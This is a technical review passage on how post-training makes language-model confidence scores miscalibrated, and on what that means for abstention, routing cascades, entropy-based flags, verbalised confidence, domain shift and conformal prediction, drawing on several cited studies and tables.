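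$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid \text{answer}) = p_{\text{base}}(y \mid \text{answer})$$

In principle, a model could therefore become almost certain of its final answer while still varying the reasoning that leads to it. Much of this change would not show up in the average token probability of a whole response, but it would show up if you sampled several responses and compared their answers. In practice, training uses a limited number of samples and can also make the reasoning less varied, so the entropy of both the answers and the reasoning is worth measuring before and after training.

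Training a model to reason can also make it better at the problems, which justifies part of its higher confidence. If accuracy on the group of questions rises from 70% to 85%, a confidence of 0.992 is too high by 14 points instead of 29. Base models that reason step by step start out underconfident on easy mathematics, so raising the share of their most common answer improves calibration at first. On harder problems, the most common answer is wrong more often, and the same increase produces overconfidence.

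This could explain why post-trained models that reasoned erred in opposite directions on the two mathematics datasets in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests. We can't tell how much of that pattern comes from verifiable rewards, because the models had been through various kinds of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after training with verifiable rewards, and their comparison of separate stages covers only SFT and DPO.

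A reward of 0 for every response without a correct answer also discourages a model from saying it doesn't know. Suppose its best guess on a group of questions is right 30% of the time, and the base model is equally likely to give that guess or write "I don't know". The average reward is 0.3 for guessing and 0 for "I don't know", so with $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of guessing rises from 0.50 to 0.95. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks score responses the same way, so a developer who optimises for them also has an incentive to train models to guess. Other rewards can penalise confident errors (see "Training methods that keep the probabilities calibrated").

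### The probability of saying an answer

Some people object that this isn't a fault. A base model's probability of 0.70 for A is a forecast of the text that comes next. After reward training, the probability is how often the model will answer A, and the two need not match. If A is 70% likely to be right, a helpful assistant should answer A every time, just as a doctor who thinks one diagnosis is 70% likely doesn't give three patients in ten the less likely one. On this view, a post-trained model's probabilities describe a policy, a rule for choosing what to write, and should not be read as the chance of being correct.

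The objection is right about what the training does. In the worked example, training makes the model overconfident but also raises the share of sampled answers that are right from 58% to almost 70%, which most users would welcome. The objection also explains why better rewards alone won't restore calibration. But it doesn't help a system that already uses these probabilities to decide which answers to trust, because the answer given a probability of 0.992 is still wrong 30% of the time, whether we call that number a mistaken belief or a misread policy.

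It matters more whether the original forecast survives somewhere in the model. In the idealised case, it does. With two answers and a reward for correctness, the new log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability. This expression always increases with $p$, so anyone who knows $\beta$ can work back from 0.992 to 0.70. In a real model, the shift also depends on tone, length, errors in the reward and how far training got, and these differ between questions. Two answers with the same probability in the base model can end up with different ones, and no single formula can then recover both.

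P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is right, has the same problem because "True" is itself a response. If the answer is 70% likely to be right, "True" is the better response, so reward training pushes its probability towards 1. A stated percentage can avoid this, since "70%" could be the best response when the chance really is 70%. If post-training changed only the policy and the model could still report its forecast when asked, stated percentages should remain well calibrated.

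In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, when the models had to rate each of the four options in turn, the ECE of their stated percentages was higher after post-training for all six models, with and without the chat template. The test was demanding because three of the four options were wrong and the models had to recognise each of them separately. Leng and colleagues' finding offers one explanation. If the reward favours high stated confidence, a model can receive a higher reward for stating "95%" even when "70%" would be accurate, so training also shapes the number it states.

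The objection also describes an extreme case, in which a model always gives its best answer. The Gemma models come close to this, but the Llama models don't, and their probabilities are neither forecasts nor fixed choices. A 0.9 from such a model can be interpreted only after checking how often the model is right when it gives a 0.9 on the same kind of question.

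## What overconfident probabilities do to abstention and routing

Many systems abstain from answering when a model's confidence is low, or route the question to a stronger model or a person. Overconfidence can harm these decisions. If the confidence scores are too high but right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones, rescaling the scores can correct the problem. Rescaling can't help if the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

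### A threshold on the wrong scale

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and declining to answer earns nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

The expected score is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8, so the system should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. For a general penalty $c$, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$.

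Now suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.95 on each of 200 questions but gets only 70% of them right. Since 0.95 is above the threshold, the system answers them all. If that confidence were accurate, it would get 190 right and 10 wrong and earn 150 points. It actually gets 140 right and 60 wrong and loses 100 points, whereas abstaining would have lost none.

With a correct confidence of 0.70 for every question, the system would abstain on all of them and score 0. It can do better only if the confidences help separate the questions the model is likely to get right from the rest. Suppose the model had reported 0.97 on 100 of the questions and got 90 right, and reported 0.93 on the other 100 and got 50 right. The average confidence and accuracy are the same as before, and a threshold of 0.8 still loses 100 points. But with a threshold of 0.95, the system answers only the first 100 questions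 and earns 90 − 40 = 50 points. Rescaling 0.97 to 0.90 and 0.93 to 0.50 has the same effect and lets the system keep its threshold of 0.8. If the model reports 0.95 for every question, no threshold or rescaling can separate the two groups.

Some uses of confidence scores depend only on how the scores rank answers. If a company can afford human review of 20% of answers, it can send reviewers the 20% with the lowest confidence, however inflated the scores are. But if it calculates a confidence threshold from its costs, the scores must also be accurate. The same is true for a router that sends each question to two models and keeps the more confident answer. If one model reports 0.99 when it is right 70% of the time, and the other reports 0.80 when it is right 80% of the time, the router will choose the answer that is less likely to be right, even if each model ranks its own answers perfectly.

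### Does the ranking survive post-training?

In the idealised case of a reward for correct answers, post-training raises all the confidences but keeps their order. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested how well real chat models rank their answers. They gave 14 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, in two phrasings, and collected about 600,000 responses. They located the letter that stated the answer in each response and recorded its probability, so the method also works when a reply starts with other words.

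Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but for the ten most accurate, confidence predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and phrasing. Plaut and colleagues tested abstention by giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 2 for a wrong one. They set each model's threshold using only 20 labelled questions. The table gives scores per 100 questions for six of the models.

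| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score, always answering | Score with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.291 | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.569 | 0.635 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.672 | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.673 | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.784 | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.866 | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo show that abstention helps more when a model's confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones. The two are equally accurate and score about the same without abstention, but abstention raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's score three times as much. The large improvements for weak models are less impressive because refusing every question would score 0, and five of the 14 models still scored below that with abstention.

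Across the 14 models, AUROC rose strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that ranking will improve as models become more capable but calibration won't. The evidence that calibration won't improve is weak. With 14 models, a measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with true values from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could improve considerably with accuracy. Ranking also depends on the questions. On WinoGrande, a set of sentences with deliberately confusing pronouns, the average AUROC was only 0.58, although the models were about as accurate there as on the other sets.

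All 14 were chat models, so we can't tell from the study how much of their ranking ability they lost in post-training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2 70B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured ranking by the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the average accuracy as a system answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Both this measure and ECE were generally worse after the training.

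Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) got a different result in a larger and more recent study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and compared three measures of confidence: the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, a percentage stated by the model, and a score that a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave to the response's wording, based on hedges such as "probably". Their main finding was that the hedging score worked best on average. Because only one of the three measures used token probabilities, this doesn't show how good token probabilities are in themselves.

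Tao and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 before and after post-training. Post-training made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved their ranking. The ECE of their geometric mean got worse at all six sizes, rising from 0.36 to 0.41 on average. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.64 on average and improved at five of the six sizes. Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved both calibration and ranking on all three measures, but their full results don't support the calibration claim for token probabilities.

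The same six models averaged an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.78 with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched on. Part of this gain may be an artefact of excluding responses. Tao and colleagues dropped those from which they couldn't extract an answer, 17% on average across the study, and reasoning models often ran out of space before answering. If this happened mostly on hard questions, the remaining questions were easier than the full test.

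The Qwen3 and Llama 2 results come from different models, tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other. The geometric mean also reflects wording, and post-training may improve its ranking just by making the wording of responses more uniform. ECE and AUROC can also rank models differently. In Tao and colleagues' results, the smallest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode had an ECE of 0.375, five times GPT-4.1's 0.074, but its AUROC was slightly higher (0.71 against 0.68).

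### Routing when confidence reaches exactly 1

In a cascade, a common form of routing, a small, cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a larger model if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, measured how often models' probabilities were exactly 0 or 1, which signifies complete certainty. For multiple-choice questions, they used the highest option probability. For free-text answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "yes".

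| Share of questions with complete certainty | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 45.7% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

On MMLU, GPT-4o Mini gave 45.7% of its answers a confidence of exactly 1.0, so a router can't use confidence to rank them. It must either keep them all, which means forwarding at most 54.3% of the questions, or forward every question. GPT-4o Mini got about 25% of the questions wrong, and a router that keeps the answers with a confidence of 1.0 misses any errors among them.

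Zellinger and Thomson suggest that the exact certainties may come from optimisations such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so a system that stored probabilities in this format would round anything above about 0.998 to 1. The idealised reward training described earlier turned a probability of 0.90 into 0.99996, and it would move 0.95 even closer to 1. Such a system would round both to 1 and could no longer rank one answer above the other.

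Just below 1, the ranking survives but is hard to use, because small differences matter a great deal. Zellinger and Thomson spread these values out before correcting them:

$$\xi(p) = \ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Each time the gap between the probability and 1 halves, $\xi$ rises by 0.69, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises $\xi$ as much as going from 0.50 to 0.75. A logistic regression fitted to about 300 labelled examples per task then predicts the chance of a right answer from $\xi$. For GPT-4o Mini on MMLU, this gave an ECE of 0.047 on new questions, compared with 0.148 for a regression on the original probabilities.

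At $p = 1$ the formula gives infinity, so Zellinger and Thomson replaced each infinite value with the largest finite value in their training examples. Answers tied at $p = 1$ therefore stay tied, and the low ECE doesn't help the router find the errors among them.

Sampling several answers could break some of the ties, but it rarely makes sense in a cascade. When Zellinger and Thomson compared prices, Llama 3.1 405B typically cost 15 times as much to run as the 8B version. Fifteen samples from the small model would therefore cost as much as one from the large model.

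A cascade also changes which questions the larger model receives. The small model forwards the ones that are difficult for it, so the larger model is less accurate on them than it is overall. Deciding whether forwarding is worthwhile therefore requires comparing the two models on the forwarded questions.

### Methods built on entropy

Some systems flag an answer when the entropy is high, but post-training lowers entropy whether or not the answers become more accurate. The table extends the idealised example of reward training with two possible answers and $\beta = 0.1$.

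| Accuracy of the top answer | Entropy in the base model | Entropy after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.0004 |

With two answers, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a top probability of 0.8, the threshold in the abstention example. A system that abstains above 0.5 would correctly decline the groups in the first three rows when using the base model, but only the group in the first row after reward training. The order of the groups hasn't changed, so a much lower threshold, such as 0.01, would work again. An entropy threshold taken from work on base models will therefore usually be too high for a chat model.

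Estimating the entropy from samples loses more information. After the training in the example, all ten samples would agree on about 92% of the questions in the 0.70 group and on nearly all in the 0.90 group. The estimated semantic entropy would be zero for most questions in both groups, although their token probabilities (0.992 and 0.99996) still differ.

Real models don't always collapse this far, especially when they reason before answering. For seven post-trained Qwen3 models, Tao and colleagues drew ten more responses to each question and measured the share that gave the same letter as the original. At every model size, this share had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the 32B model, the share had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.15 and 0.69 for the geometric mean. The models' answers evidently still varied enough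 between attempts for disagreement to be informative.

Entropy looks much worse in one direct test, but the result is hard to trust. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues report an area under the accuracy–coverage curve of 0.55 for entropy and 0.87 for the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Ranking answers at random would score about the same as the model's overall accuracy. Even a perfect ranking could reach 0.87 only if that accuracy was at least 0.53, and it was almost certainly higher. Entropy therefore probably did worse than chance, which may mean that the answers were ranked in the wrong direction.

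### Asking the model for its confidence instead

People often advise ignoring a chat model's probabilities and asking it how confident it is. Tian and colleagues found that this verbalised confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured a much higher ECE for verbalised confidence than for option letters. The two studies asked models for their confidence in quite different situations.

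Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B Chat on short factual questions. The models answered in their own words. Many closed models didn't return token probabilities, so they estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples, as in semantic confidence. For verbalised confidence, they asked the model for an answer and the probability that it was right. In another version, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each and kept the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

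| Model and dataset | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

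Asking for several guesses made the most difference on the harder sets, perhaps because it makes the model consider alternatives. On TruthfulQA, verbalised confidence can reveal uncertainty that sampling misses when a model repeats the same myth every time. GPT-4 stated much lower confidence on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets.

Better calibration didn't always come with a better ranking of answers. When Llama 2 70B Chat gave one guess and stated its confidence, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve fell from 0.87 to 0.79 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.65 on SciQ. Claude 1 had similar losses. For these models, stated confidence would be a poor way to select answers to check, despite its lower ECE on TriviaQA. The wording of the request also affected calibration. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ECE on SciQ was 0.07 when it gave four guesses with their probabilities in one response, and 0.34 when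 it gave one answer and then rated it in a second response.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures come from the test described earlier, in which six open-weight models rated each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn. The researchers measured P(True) and also asked for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average ECE over the six models, with the option letters for comparison.

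| Measure | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Much of the 0.608 ECE comes from the design of the test, so it is weaker evidence against verbalised confidence than it seems. A model that answers 85% of questions correctly, and states 85% confidence in any answer presented as its own, would have an ECE of 0 in normal use, where it rates only the answer it chose. In this test, three of every four answers it rates are wrong, so the average accuracy would be 25% and the ECE 0.60.

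With the chat template, the options also appeared as the model's own earlier replies, although it had not chosen them. A model's choice of an answer is normally some evidence that the answer is correct, and that evidence is missing here. The researchers also corrected for number length by subtracting each percentage's log probability in a prompt without the question, so the percentage they scored may not be the one the model would have written.

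The test does show that the models' confidences are inconsistent with each other. The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%, but when the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was about 200% to 315%, depending on the measure. A system that asks a model to rate candidate answers one by one, for example after a search, will therefore get several high ratings for answers that can't all be right. The base models did badly with percentages too, so post-training explains only part of the problem.

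Tao and colleagues compare a stated percentage with token probabilities for the one answer that the model chose, which neither of the other two studies does. On MMLU-Pro, each model wrote a short explanation, an option letter and a percentage in the same response.

| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated percentage | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
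| GPT-4.1 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.646 | 0.706 |
| Grok 3 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.703 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.615 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.688 | 0.689 |

For all five OpenAI models with both measures of confidence, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the token probabilities were better calibrated, but the stated percentages ranked the answers better. This is the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for Llama 2. For Grok 3, the stated percentages were better in both respects. The low ECE of the token probabilities may be partly luck, as in Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests.

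The hedging score had the best average results of Tao and colleagues' three measures, but some of its success came from detecting badly formatted responses rather than low confidence. Small models often didn't follow the requested format, and the judging model gave low scores to those responses, many of which were also wrong. The score also requires running a second model on every answer.

Tian and colleagues' results support asking large chat models for several guesses on short factual questions when the alternative is drawing a small number of samples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results are a reason not to have a model rate competing answers separately. For a single answer to a multiple-choice question, whether the stated percentage or the token probability is the better measure depends on the model. In all five rows above, the stated percentage ranked answers at least as well as the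 token probabilities, so it is the one to try first when deciding which answers a person should check. However, stated percentages tend to cluster on a few round values, and a threshold can't separate answers that all have a stated percentage of 95%. The same problem occurs with answers that all have a token probability of exactly 1.

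## How miscalibration changes with subject, difficulty and language

A confidence threshold or correction that works on one set of questions may fail on questions that are harder, cover another subject, or use another language or format. A domain shift is any such difference between the questions used to measure or correct a model's confidence and those the model answers later.

Some shifts do no harm. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.95 and on 60% of those it gives with confidence 0.75, so a correction replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.75 with 0.60. If the new questions are harder but the model responds by giving 0.75 more often, its accuracy and average confidence fall together and the correction still fits. The correction is an estimate of

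$$g(c) = \mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c)$$

and it stays accurate as long as this relation holds, no matter how often each confidence occurs.

Problems arise when the relation between confidence and accuracy changes. If the model still gives 0.95 to answers that are now right only half the time, a correction that lowers 0.95 to 0.80 leaves confidence 30 points too high. Confidence can also become worse at ranking answers, for example if answers at 0.95 are now right no more often than answers at 0.75. This concern predates chat models. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, cites 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues for the point that reliable confidence on the training distribution may become unreliable elsewhere.

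### Harder problems, same confidence

In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, accuracy falls on harder problems while confidence stays about the same. The table compares GSM8K with the harder GSMHard, measuring confidence as the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens' probabilities. The average confidences are inferred by adding ECE to accuracy, which is exact if a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

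| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSMHard | Confidence, GSM8K | Confidence, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.350 | 0.990 | 0.972 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.775 | 0.258 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 0.650 | 0.320 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.958 | 0.810 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.938 | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

When the problems became harder, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 47 points but its confidence fell by only about 2, so its ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.622. Answer tokens mostly copy the result of the reasoning, so a user could not have detected the added difficulty from their probabilities.

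### Moving a correction to other problems or another model

Ma and colleagues also fitted corrections on one combination of model and dataset and applied them unchanged to the others. They used isotonic regression and Platt scaling (see "Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples"). Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with a fitted accuracy that never falls as confidence rises. Their version of Platt scaling for answer tokens divides the logits by a fitted temperature. The table gives the ECE in each case for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

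| Correction | Fitted on | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| Isotonic | Llama, GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.413 | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Isotonic | Llama, GSMHard | 0.355 | 0.064 | 0.341 | 0.113 |
| Isotonic | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.150 | 0.019 | 0.264 |
| Isotonic | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.345 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.077 |
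| Platt | Llama, GSM8K | 0.080 | 0.539 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| Platt | Llama, GSMHard | 0.379 | 0.091 | 0.062 | 0.295 |
| Platt | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.295 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Platt | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.830 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.131 |

Corrections fitted on GSM8K always improved the same model's calibration on GSMHard, but large errors remained. Of the four corrections fitted on GSMHard and applied to the same model on GSM8K, three made calibration worse, and the fourth, Platt scaling for Qwen, lowered ECE only from 0.062 to 0.051.

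A simple approximation explains this asymmetry. The raw confidences are almost all close to 1, so an isotonic correction mostly replaces them with the model's accuracy on the dataset where it was fitted, $a_s$. If accuracy on the new dataset is $a_t$, the corrected confidence is off by $|a_s - a_t|$, while the raw one was off by about $1 - a_t$. The correction helps if

$$|a_s - a_t| < 1 - a_t$$

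A correction from an easier dataset always helps, because it lowers the confidence without lowering it too far, but one from a harder dataset helps only if $a_s > 2a_t - 1$. For Llama on GSM8K, $a_s$ would have to be above 0.65, but Llama's accuracy on GSMHard is 0.35. The approximation predicts a transferred error of 0.47 for Llama in both directions, and the measured errors were 0.41 and 0.36. For Qwen it predicts 0.24, and the measured errors were 0.26 and 0.30. The corrected confidence is therefore about equally wrong in both directions, but the original error was much larger on GSMHard.

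Moving a correction between models can fail for a different reason. Qwen answers 94% of GSM8K questions correctly and Llama 82%, so by the rule above, Qwen's correction should have helped Llama. Instead, the isotonic correction raised Llama's ECE by 0.458 and Platt scaling by 0.658.

The isotonic result implies that nearly every Llama answer received a confidence of about 0.20. The ECE of 0.624 is about 0.20 below Llama's accuracy of 82%, and a constant confidence of 0.20 would give the same Brier score, 0.534. Qwen's probabilities cluster more tightly near 1 than Llama's, so a probability a little below 1 is unusual for Qwen and was probably a sign of error, but it is normal for Llama. On GSMHard the same correction lowered Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.150. This is not evidence that the correction transferred well, because a constant 0.20 is closer to Llama's 35% accuracy on GSMHard than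 to 82%.

Platt scaling probably failed because the two models' logits have different scales. Ma and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.82 for Llama on GSM8K and 3.90 for Qwen. If one token's logit in Llama 3.1 is 30 above all the others, its probability is 0.99 at a temperature of 1.82 but only 0.02 at 3.90, because each of the other tokens in the vocabulary of about 128,000 gains a little probability. Llama's ECE of 0.824 equals its accuracy, as expected if nearly all its confidences had fallen close to 0. Llama's temperatures were too low to change Qwen's probabilities much.

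Ma and colleagues advise fitting a correction on the target model and on problems of matching difficulty. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that a version of its method that relies on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred from one mathematics dataset to another.

### Errors that cancel between groups of questions

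A model can look calibrated overall because overconfidence on one subject cancels underconfidence on another, as in the earlier example of history and law questions. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, therefore use a stricter definition, which requires calibration within each group:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = s) = p$$

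Questions can be grouped in any way. Manggala and colleagues used a small language model to turn each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then repeatedly split the lists into smaller groups so that similar questions ended up together.

One remedy is a separate correction for each group, but small groups have too few labelled answers for this. Manggala and colleagues therefore first fit one model to all groups:

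$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct}) = \sigma\bigl(B_0 + U_s + (B_1 + V_s)\,h\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the original confidence and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. All groups share $B_0$ and $B_1$, while $U_s$ and $V_s$ adjust the level and slope for group $s$. The fit keeps these adjustments small unless the data support them, so a group with few answers stays close to the overall correction. A second step sorts the results into bins within each group.

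The test used confidences that the models wrote out as numbers, not token probabilities. For a Mistral model on MMLU, the average gap within groups was 0.64 before correction and 0.26 after ordinary Platt scaling. Separate corrections for each group reduced it to 0.20, and the shared model reduced it to 0.15. Results for Gemma were almost the same. The group methods target this error directly, so part of their advantage is expected. The shared model also gave higher accuracy among confident answers than ordinary Platt scaling did, which is better evidence that it helps.

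How finely one can split the questions depends on the number of labels. With $N$ labelled answers in total and at least $b$ in each bin, Manggala and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\alpha$, every bin's corrected confidence is within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/b\alpha)}{2(b-1)}}$$

of the true accuracy. For 1,000 answers, 50 per bin and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.25, a very loose guarantee. They recommend about 300 per bin for a guarantee of 0.1, which leaves room for only three bins. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case, but a table of 50 subjects with 20 answers each can't support 50 separate corrections.

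*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) groups answers by features of the model's reasoning as well as by topic. On four question sets, adding the reasoning-based groups lowered the Brier score by only 0.003 to 0.008 compared with using topics alone.

### From TriviaQA to Natural Questions

In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) combine a systematic review with their own tests on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Natural Questions is the harder set, and they treat it as outside the models' usual domain. The table shows results for the probability of the response, from prompts that included worked examples.

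| Model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, Natural Questions | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.044 | 0.328 | 0.621 | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.539 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.205 | 0.765 | 0.670 |

All four models were much worse calibrated on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. In Abbasli and colleagues' table, AUROC fell by 12% for GPT-4o and 3% for Llama, and rose slightly for Mistral and Qwen. Their text reports drops of 15–22%, but among all their comparisons with TriviaQA, only the 18% drop for DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence is in that range. Calibration therefore worsened more than the ranking of answers by confidence, although an AUROC already close to 0.5, like Llama's, has little room to fall.

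The effect of corrections on Natural Questions depended heavily on the model. Temperature scaling lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.539 to 0.016 and Mistral's from 0.328 to 0.239, but hardly changed GPT-4o's. It more than doubled Llama's, from 0.197 to 0.437. Platt scaling also doubled Llama's ECE, to 0.396, but improved its Brier score from 0.417 to 0.333. The two metrics can disagree because the Brier score squares errors, which gives more weight to a few very large errors than to many moderate ones.

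The grading may explain some of these errors. Abbasli and colleagues judged correctness partly with BLEU, a score that counts words and phrases shared with a reference answer. They acknowledge that BLEU is sensitive to length. A right answer in a long sentence can therefore count as wrong, which makes the model look overconfident.

Training methods can also fail when applied to a different set of factual questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, had errors of up to 1.0 when moved from PopQA to TriviaQA.

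### Language, specialist fields, format and recent events

There is little evidence on how calibration varies with language. *Binary Agreement* used PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems, in eight languages. It split the languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, then fitted corrections on one group and tested them on the other. Across eight such tests, raw token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the paper's own method, BASC (see "Correcting the probabilities without labels"). These averages don't show whether a model is more overconfident in Finnish than in English. A direct test would be to translate the same labelled questions into each language and compare the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Stated confidence needs a separate test because, as Abbasli and colleagues point out, people express doubt differently across languages and cultures.

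Specialist fields don't all shift calibration in the same direction, and models differ within a field. On the medical licensing questions described earlier, GPT-3.5 was far more overconfident than GPT-4. Good calibration on such an exam is also weak evidence of good calibration on a doctor's own questions, which come without answer options and may leave out relevant facts. Testing on real questions from the field avoids changing the subject and the format at the same time.

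Format alone can change calibration. When Abbasli and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.205 to 0.117 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.197 to 0.429 for Llama. Some of these changes could again come from grading longer responses by word overlap. Kadavath and colleagues' "none of the above" test is a cleaner test of format because only the options differed.

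Events after training can change the right answer to a question, but they don't change the model. Suppose a model answers questions about who holds various offices with 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time, and then a fifth of the offices change hands. If it never names the new holder, its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, but its confidence stays at 0.9. Neither sampling more answers nor applying a correction fitted before the changes will detect this overconfidence. Evaluators need recent questions with up-to-date answers, and should score them separately from questions about stable facts.

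### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single confidence score. The set should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

For lettered questions, the method takes $n$ labelled questions and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability of the right option. It sorts the scores from low to high. The threshold $q$ is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. For a new question, the set contains every option with a probability of at least $1-q$. With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.92, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.08. At temperature 1, the set for the earlier question about the planet with the shortest year would be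 Mercury (0.81) and Venus (0.11).

The guarantee requires the new question to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) broke this requirement by setting the threshold on one subject and testing it on another. They used 16 open-weight models and a version of MMLU with 17 subjects and six options per question, and tested all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. For every model, there were pairs where the sets contained the right answer much less than 90% of the time. For several models, more than half the pairs fell below 90%.

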